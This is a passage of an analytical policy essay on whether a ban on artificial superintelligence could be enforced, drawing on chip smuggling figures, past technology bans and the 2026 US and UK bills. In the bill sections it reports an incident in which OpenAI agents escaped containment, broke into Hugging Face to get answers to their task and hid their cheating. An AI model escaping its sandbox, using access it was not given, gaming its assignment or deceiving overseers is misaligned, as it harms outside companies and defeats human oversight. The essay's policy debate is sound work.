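Even the "tens or hundreds" of chips a year that CNAS once considered ideal could therefore be enough for a training run above the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, which could reach that limit in ten days. At the same price per chip, the $510 million of servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme would contain about 10,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight months.

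A project could break the treaty without building ASI, since the frontier models of 2025 also took more compute than the treaty allows. If ASI needed at least 10²⁷ operations, then to finish within a year a project would have to collect a tenth of all the chips smuggled in several years, and it would be much easier to notice. But if algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after five years the same project would need only about 260 chips.

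If Chinese cooperation stopped 99% of the smuggling, a single project that obtained all 6,600 remaining chips could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Stopping 99.99% would leave 66 chips, just enough for a run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Stopping 99% would be enough if dangerous training needs 10²⁷ FLOP, as long as research into better algorithms also stopped. But if dangerous training needs only 10²⁴ FLOP, even stopping 99.99% would leave almost no margin.

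## The history of technologies that states tried to stop

The American chip controls are only four years old, but a ban on ASI might have to last for decades. Older technologies that governments or scientists tried to stop provide a longer record.

Yudkowsky and Soares find this record encouraging. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they list industries that American regulation slows down, including drugs, housing and nuclear power, and add that every state licenses hairdressers. But most of these rules govern who may sell something that already exists, whereas a ban on ASI would have to prevent anyone from building the first one. The six cases below are closer to that.

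| Technology | Did the ban come first? | Could outsiders see violations? | Who enforced it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No, five states had tested them by 1968 | Often, but some programmes stayed secret for years | Inspectors, great powers and sometimes air forces | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | No | Rarely | Nobody | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
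| Blinding lasers | Before wide use, but after the first models | Mainly if an army used them | Each state's own armed forces | No army has used them widely |
| Human reproductive cloning | Yes | After a birth, if at all | National governments | No confirmed case |
| Gene-edited children | Yes, in many countries | After a birth, if at all | National governments | Three births in China |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes, but only as a request from scientists | Perhaps, since few laboratories could try | Researchers and their funders | Nobody has made any |

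### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed within a year. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations authority should own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces his plan to an earlier American report whose writers thought inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted an international authority to own all uranium mines and to spread its nuclear plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the scheme collapsed.

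Baruch made this plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He wanted swift punishment for violators that no Security Council member could veto. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, requiring states to destroy all nuclear weapons within three months. It also left states to punish violators under their own laws and kept the veto.

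A UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. But the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The United States and the Soviet Union both continued weapons work during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

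*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws the lesson from this failure that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Amodei's pacing proposal has this problem because it would preserve the American lead. MIRI's draft treaty avoids it by giving the United States and China equal power, but this would restore the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

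Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in the episode, because a frightening technology and a sense of international crisis turned a radical idea into official American policy within months. But people in 1946 had just lived through a world war and had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. AI might not demonstrate its dangers as clearly until it was too late. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing much from a single case, since one large shock could have changed its outcome.

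### How well non-proliferation has worked

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being. Other members promised not to acquire any and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they could get help with peaceful nuclear energy.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked well by the standards of the 1960s. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (quoted in Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). He was warning about what could happen if diplomacy failed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted only nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026, with about 12,187 warheads between them (SIPRI yearbook, 2026). The legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken*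 (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

The record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is poor by the standard a ban on ASI would need to meet, which is that no project succeeds. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have all built their first nuclear weapon since the treaty took effect in 1970, an average of one state every 14 years. If successful ASI projects appeared at random at the same rate, the chance of getting through 30 years without one would be e^(−30/14), or about 12%.

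However, only one of the four, North Korea, had joined the treaty before it built a weapon. At a rate of one failure in 56 years, the chance of getting through 30 years without a failure would be 59%. Nobody knows whether ASI will be easier or harder to build than a bomb, so neither figure is a forecast. But the gap between them suggests that much depends on getting every capable state to join.

Great powers did much of the enforcement of nuclear non-proliferation, which has mostly restrained weaker states while the strongest kept their weapons. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to end secret nuclear work. A ban on ASI would have to restrain the strongest states first, and neither the United States nor China has a protector that could press it to give up ASI in the same way.

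Inspectors have also missed important violations. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites without discovering its secret weapons programme. The IAEA later created an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can refuse to sign it.

Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that people also doubted nuclear cooperation, yet nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. That shows states can own a dangerous weapon without using it, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody could safely own an ASI.

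### When governments bombed nuclear sites

MIRI's draft treaty would allow attacks on data centres as a last resort, so past attacks on nuclear sites are relevant. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) studied every such attack they could find since 1941. Most took place during wars. The only two they found in peacetime were both by Israel, on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a reactor in Syria in 2007. Israel had already fought several wars against both countries.

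The attack on Osirak destroyed the reactor but made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, found that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The programme had to take a slower technical route, and France refused to help Iraq's nuclear work again, but Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon ten years later, when the Gulf War interrupted the programme.

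Iraq's Osirak reactor was under international inspection when Israel bombed it in 1981. Many of the other targets that Fuhrmann covers in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were also under inspection when they were attacked. A government that expects to be attacked even if it admits inspectors has less reason to admit them.

The Syrian reactor is a better case for using force, since Syria never rebuilt it. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center summary of Braut-Hegghammer's research, suggests that attacks are most likely to end programmes that have barely begun. A state that has already mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its leaders may want a deterrent against the next attack. On this view, bombing might discourage a small country from starting an ASI project but would be much less likely to stop the United States or China. The United States considered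 attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but never did.

Iran is the most recent test of whether an attack can stop a nuclear program. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that one would work there, because Iran had spread out its nuclear sites and might have secret ones. In June 2025, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known operating enrichment plants. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Iran has not since let inspectors into the bombed sites or explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

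Inspectors had planned to visit a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a second war began in February 2026 and that attackers hit nuclear sites again. Inspections were a key part of the interim deal to end that war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). But in the quarter before the IAEA board met in November, inspectors visited only an undamaged power station.

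The attacks have set back Iran's enrichment, and Iran is not among the nine nuclear-armed states that SIPRI lists. They also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Bombing a data centre could have the same result. Unlike uranium, a trained model can also be copied, so a government could send a copy to another country before an attack.

### Biological weapons and the treaty without inspectors

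Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars member states from ever developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and often only the purpose differs. The convention has no inspectors, but a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

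The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention but greatly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Across the whole programme, tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

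The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret ASI project. Its size should have made it especially likely to leak, but it violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention for more than a decade before a senior insider described it to the West. Its staff lived in a closed country, and many believed that the United States was breaking the convention too.

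In the 1990s, states negotiated a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought inspectors would miss real violations and expose commercial and military secrets. Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets prevents most arms control.

The Biological Weapons Convention did some good, since it made biological weapons shameful, and the Soviet Union never used its secret arsenal in a war. But a ban on ASI could not partly succeed in this way if secretly building one were enough to cause a disaster.

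### Blinding lasers

In 1995 states agreed a protocol that bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already advertising one, and the United States cancelled a laser weapon of its own that year. The protocol does not forbid research or provide for inspections. No army has used blinding lasers widely since.

The ban on blinding laser weapons was easy to accept because armies gave up very little. They could keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, and the protocol does not prohibit blindness that these lasers cause incidentally. Commanders also had plenty of other ways to disable enemy soldiers. An army that gave up ASI might be giving up the most powerful weapon in history, if it could be controlled.

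### Cloned and gene-edited children

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996. The Council of Europe agreed a protocol against cloning human beings in 1998, and dozens of countries passed laws against it. The UN adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because its members disagreed about whether to ban cloning for research as well. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

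Laws against human cloning may be only part of the reason no one is known to have cloned a person. Dolly the sheep was the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades later, they implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy babies. A doctor who tried to clone a person would risk many miscarriages and sick children. Also, few parents want a clone.

Editing the genes of embryos is easier, and restraint failed there. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited children until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. The Statement on Superintelligence sets very similar conditions. Three years after the summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was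 born in 2019.

Several foreign scientists knew about He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies, but none of them stopped him. Chinese guidelines prohibited what he did, but no criminal law dealt with it specifically, so a court imprisoned him for three years for practising medicine illegally. China then made such work a crime. The punishment probably deterred others, as nobody has announced another such birth. But in 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos, so the ban may soon face more commercial pressure.

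He Jiankui needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment to edit the genes of human embryos. If algorithms keep improving, the resources needed for a dangerous AI project could become closer to his than to those of a nuclear programme.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. They thought it would take at least a decade before anyone could make one. They asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had worked towards mirror life.

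Of the six technologies, mirror bacteria are the most like ASI as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it. The danger comes from making the first one, which would threaten its makers along with everyone else. The scientists' response suggests that people will give up ambitious research once they believe this.

The scientists who opposed making mirror bacteria gave up much less than AI companies would in a halt. Mirror bacteria have no large market, and the scientists did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs. It is also much too early to call their effort a success.

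In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined the DNA of different species, and laboratories apparently complied. The pause ended the following year, after scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. This is a good precedent for a short pause among a few hundred specialists who knew one another.

### LeCun and the jet engine

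After the political scientist Francis Fukuyama shared Miotti's essay in June 2026, Yann LeCun replied that banning superintelligence would be like banning jet engines in 1920. In a similar earlier comparison, quoted in Madhyamam's *AI not a threat to humanity*, he said that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one. Engineers later made jet engines reliable by building them.

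People have several times banned something that did not exist yet, although part of his objection is that nobody can sensibly do this. Countries banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a person. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and nobody has shown that any state has done it. Maas lists other weapons that states imagined but never built. Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, proposed one of them, a 10-gigaton bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

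Early bans do not always last. At The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or similar new devices for five years. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, several great powers refused to renew the ban in 1907, and Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in 1911. The 1899 conference also banned shells designed only to spread poison gas, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead.

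The Cambridge Blog's *Technological Internationalism* (2021) describes proposals between 1920 and 1950 to put aviation, and later atomic energy, under international control. Winston Churchill supported such a plan for air forces, according to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, which calls the campaign for international control one of the few broad campaigns against a technology as dangerous in itself. None of these plans took effect. The victors of the First World War forbade Germany to have an air force, but Germany secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union, openly abandoned the ban in 1935, and flew the first jet aircraft in 1939.

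The other part of LeCun's objection is that engineers learn to make a machine safe by building it. This worked for jets because the people who weren't on board survived the crashes and could learn from them. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner, and two of them broke apart in the air in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators studied the wreckage and found metal fatigue, and engineers designed better aircraft. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether AI developers could also get a second try after a failure, and the history of aviation cannot settle that dispute.

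### Why AI may be harder to stop

AI differs from most of these cases chiefly in its commercial value. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) looks for earlier attempts to restrict technologies that could raise economic output tenfold, and finds hardly any. The closest may be Britain's attempt to keep other countries from getting its industrial machinery. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but other countries still acquired the technology. Samuel Slater, who had learned the cotton trade in an English mill, left for America in 1789 and soon built working machines there from memory.

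England's attempt to withhold the spinning machine is closer to American chip controls than to a joint ban, since every other country wanted the machine. If the governments of all the leading industrial countries had believed it was dangerous enough to give up the profits, Slater would have had nowhere to go.

Military and civilian uses of AI are also hard to separate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with successful cases of arms control on eight points and judges AI less suited to control on most of them. It treats this dual use as the most important barrier to control, because restricting military AI would also restrict AI that makes a country richer. Even a treaty that allowed existing models and narrow tools would forbid the general models that companies expect to be most profitable.

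The same paper points out that earlier treaties came after people had used the weapons and learned from the results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. The paper conjectures that with AI, governments will have less time between getting good evidence that a system is dangerous and the system's deployment.

Software also spreads in ways that uranium cannot. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that need specific materials found in only some places. A computer program can be copied and sent abroad without mining or shipping anything. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export, but copies of PGP, an encryption program Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, quickly spread abroad. His supporters later printed the code as a book, which people could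 legally export and scan back into a computer. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its restrictions.

Advanced AI chips are more like uranium than like the encryption program PGP, so the comparison with PGP applies mainly to algorithms and finished models. That comparison is a reason to doubt that a ban on research would hold for long.

### Which cases people remember

Anyone who argues from history can choose examples that suit their case. People who favour a ban tend to mention cloning, and their opponents mention gunpowder or the steam engine.

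Maas thinks people are too pessimistic about stopping technologies because they remember the weapons that states built better than the ones states abandoned. He has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more analysis. His published examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a Soviet forerunner of the internet.

Some of these technologies probably disappeared because they were too expensive or did not work well. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but a simpler explanation is that petrol cars could travel much further. He also counts a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan as restraint, though historians dispute how far the shoguns really gave up guns. These cases are weak evidence about whether states could stop a technology that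 works and that rich companies want.

Six cases would be too few for a reliable estimate even if they had not been hand-picked. A kind of ban that works only 61% of the time would still produce six successes in a row one time in 20. The actual record is weaker, since three of the six bans had serious failures and the ban on mirror life is only two years old.

### What successful bans had in common

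The bans that have held best concerned things few people badly wanted. Armies had alternatives to blinding lasers, and parents had alternatives to cloning. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that a ban can also succeed against an established industry if its customers can switch to something else. Chemical companies developed substitutes to sell instead. The protocol also barred members from trading in the banned chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

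MIRI's draft copies the trade rule by restricting chip sales to outsiders. Substitutes for ASI are harder to find. Specialised medical AI might provide some of the cures that people hope to get from ASI, but nothing else offers a government the prospect of permanent dominance.

A technology is also easier to stop when it is hard to hide. Nuclear programmes need large plants and unusual materials, which is a major reason non-proliferation has worked better than the ban on biological weapons. Frontier AI will also be hard to hide for as long as dangerous training needs large data centres.

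Maas adds that states and companies more readily abandon a project when it takes many uncertain steps and earns nothing along the way. They are also more likely to abandon one that a single institution controls or that the public dislikes. He considers these features weak or absent in AI. Each new model can earn money before anyone reaches ASI, so companies have a reason to build the next one even if they never intend to build ASI.

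ASI could still be easier to ban than nuclear weapons because, as Scher argues, a misaligned ASI would kill its builder too. Of the six cases, only mirror bacteria clearly pose the same danger to their makers, and the scientists who might have made them were among the first to call for a halt. If governments became as convinced of the danger from ASI, they might accept controls that no state has accepted before.

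No earlier ban had to suppress a technology as profitable as artificial superintelligence, find violators who might need only a small amount of hardware, and do so without a single failure. States valued nuclear weapons immensely, but the spread of those weapons to a few more countries did not end the world. Biological weapons were easy to hide, but they brought no profit and less military advantage than nuclear weapons.

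## What governments have done when asked for a ban

No country has banned ASI, but lawmakers in the United States and Britain introduced bills to do so in September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked both bills to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control. So far, support has come mainly from legislators who do not control the governments that would have to act.

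### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released the full bill on 23 September. Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive AI policy, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

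The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The table uses descriptions from Stan (2026), from *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and from the libertarian magazine Reason, which quotes the bill.

| Type of system | How the bill identifies it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
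| System with a "precursor characteristic" | It shows at least one of six listed traits | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
| Advanced AI | Its training took 10²⁵ operations or more | Pause, then federal approval |

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would end once the public wanted ASI and scientists agreed that it was safe. The bill has no such provision, so a later Congress would have to repeal the ban. Repeal would still be easier than leaving MIRI's draft treaty, which requires a year's notice and the surrender of large chip clusters.

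The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The length of the pause would therefore depend on how quickly the government set up the department. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much narrower agency, opened a year after President Obama signed the law that created it. A president who disliked the pause could end it sooner by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules, while one who favoured it could take years.

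Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the full text, compares this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any ASI, which could work only if officials found the system before it could resist.

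### Whether the ban covers AI already in use

The sponsors narrowed their definition of ASI in September. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would have banned AGI and perhaps some existing models. The full bill covers only systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, which is close to the Future of Life Institute's definition.

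Even the narrower wording requires somebody to choose which humans to compare the system with. Suppose officials test a model on 100 kinds of mental work. It does better than a typical adult at 85 of them, better than a typical professional at 45, and better than the best expert in the world at 10. The model is superintelligent by the first comparison but not by the other two. The choice of tasks also matters, since a list of mostly programming and mathematics would favour AI more than a list that mostly involved managing people.

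The other half of the definition, about destroying or disempowering humanity, resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty and is just as hard to test safely.

Critics have focused on the precursor rule. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, starting with the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others are the abilities to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

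Current AI already has several of these traits. AI agents do much of OpenAI's research, Claude has carried out cyber exploits against real systems, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to deceive their supervisors. Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would therefore outlaw the AI that frontier companies are developing today. He adds that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI".

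A court might read the rule more narrowly. METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so this part of the rule might not cover the model if "automate" meant automating the whole process. If it meant automating any part, the ban would cover much older software, such as the programs that have automatically chosen neural network settings since the 2010s. "Greatly accelerate" is no clearer, and Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether the doubling in pace METR found at Anthropic is enough.

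Casar responded that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. The sponsors' summary also suggests that some models could remain in modified form. It says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands or launching unauthorised cyberattacks. But developers do not know how to remove every such capability reliably.

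The sponsors probably intend to cover some existing models, since they cite what those models can do as a reason for the bill. That may be reasonable, because a ban meant to work in advance has to forbid something short of ASI, and automated AI research is a sensible choice. But the wording has no clear lower limit. It could cover faster chips, since they could also lead to superintelligence, and almost any chatbot, since almost any chatbot can deceive somebody.

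Unclear wording is a particular problem in a criminal law, because American courts can strike the law down if ordinary people could not tell what it forbids. Schlangen also objects that the bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a company might avoid testing its models for the listed traits in order to deny knowing about them later, although a jury might consider that reckless in itself. The ban on possession could even apply to someone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits.

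Congress has banned products by their features before. Under the federal assault weapons ban of 1994, many rifles were illegal only if they combined a detachable magazine with at least two features from a list that included bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed some of the features and kept selling similar rifles. AI companies would find it harder to do the same, because a single trait is enough to make a system illegal and customers pay for some of those traits. A model that could not find security flaws or help with AI research would be much less useful to programmers.

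### Drawing the line by compute

A limit on training compute would avoid most of these difficulties. Before starting a training run, a developer can calculate how much compute it will use, but nobody can measure what the model can do until much of the training is over.

The bill defines the pause by compute and the permanent ban by capability. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues connect the two measures by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build ASI. An American prosecutor would probably need more than a presumption to send someone to prison for 20 years, but a regulator could use one to stop a training run.

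The bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times the upper limit in the draft treaty. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a model trained just below the treaty's limit in about two years would be roughly as capable as one trained just below the bill's threshold today.

A compute threshold would become less effective as algorithms improve, and it would miss much of what developers gain by letting a model reason for longer. It would also cover harmless models, such as a very large weather model. Congress could allow exemptions for these, as the draft treaty does. It could also let the department lower the threshold without a new law, though that would give officials considerable power over the industry.

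Casar has since suggested a narrower law. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, but according to Reason, the term "recursive self-improvement" appears there only once and without a definition.

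A ban on AI building its successor would have to specify how much human involvement makes the work legal. If the ban applied whenever AI wrote most of the code for its successor, it would stop ordinary work at Anthropic, where Claude already does so. If it applied only when no person was involved, a company could comply by having one employee approve each experiment. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by restricting certain research whether a person or a machine does it.

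### Whether the United States should stop first

Some people who want strong regulation think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), written before the full text came out, he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, has called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

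Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards agreements that ban ASI. The sponsors' summary also lists export controls and cooperation with allies.

But the American pause would begin immediately, while negotiations could take years. Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in six to 12 months. If the department took as long to set up as the consumer bureau did, the pause could use up the entire American lead before any treaty existed.

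This reverses the order of the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have kept its atomic bombs until a late stage. Stopping first might persuade China that the United States was serious about the danger. It would also leave American negotiators with less to offer, because China would already have the pause it might otherwise have made concessions to get. People who are sure that ASI would kill its builder can accept this risk more easily, since they see little value in an American lead, but the bill's sponsors need votes from many people who are less sure.

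### The bill's chances in Congress

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The Senate version, S. 5493, is one of thousands of bills senators have introduced since the start of 2025, and only about 2% of bills become law in a typical Congress. If both houses don't pass it before 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

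President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. If he vetoed a ban, its supporters would need two thirds of each house to override him, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. A treaty would also need two thirds of the Senate, and a president willing to negotiate it. Trump's term runs until January 2029. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. On that timeline, waiting for the next president would leave very little time to enact a ban.

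There are some signs of support across party lines. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both oppose data centres, and some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. But the proposals the two parties have made together are much weaker. On the day Sanders announced the ban, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidance on deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams points out that companies could ignore the guidance. Other proposals in Congress would also regulate frontier AI without banning ASI.

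Sanders's use of the Hugging Face incident is an early test of how politicians respond when AI escapes control. More than a thousand agents broke out and attacked a real company, which led to a bill in Congress with little chance of passing. A more harmful incident might have more effect, as the AI Futures Project's plan assumes.

### Britain and Canada

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Britain on 8 September. ControlAI, the campaign group run by Andrea Miotti, drafted the bill, which is meant to prevent the development of ASI in Britain and beyond, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

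Sobel belongs to the governing party, but his bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP and not part of the government's programme. Such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Most compete for debate on a few Fridays in each session, and an opponent can often block one by talking until the time runs out. The second reading of Sobel's bill, when MPs first debate its general purpose, was scheduled for 13 November.

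More than 70 MPs and peers, about one in 20 members of the two houses, signed a letter on the issue. The government still refused to support a ban. Canadian lawmakers had run their own campaign in June.

These campaigns could give a treaty early members, but neither Britain nor Canada could stop ASI alone. If every country except the United States and China banned ASI, the ban would leave out about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022, based on Epoch AI's figures. A British law could still affect Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, although Google could move the work to another country.

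Some smaller countries have much more influence because the chip industry depends on them. If the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea refused to supply companies working towards ASI, that could slow development abroad, which a domestic ban in Britain or Canada could not do. A country that refused would risk American or Chinese retaliation and lose a large part of its export income.

### Trump's case for winning the race

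Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call quotes him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He also said he would drop the word "artificial" because it made superintelligence sound fake. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives were urging the UN to act that same week.

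In his argument, Trump treats ASI as a prize worth winning and assumes that the country that builds it will control it, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. If Trump believes what he said, he sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt, so reassurance about China's intentions would not change his policy unless he also became more worried about losing control of the technology.

Trump's claim of a large lead weakens the case for racing at full speed, because a country that is far ahead can take some months to work on safety and still finish first. Slowing down is most dangerous when the lead is small. Amodei's pacing proposal relies on similar reasoning.

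Trump's objection to global control applies to some treaty designs more than others. The draft from Scher and colleagues gives the United States a veto, while the earlier version included an international agency. A president who distrusted the UN could accept the newer draft more easily, though he would still have to give up on winning the AI race.

### Talks between the United States and China

Xi was on a state visit to Washington the week Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Sanders wanted Trump to use the visit to seek joint limits on AI with Xi, among them a superintelligence ban. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

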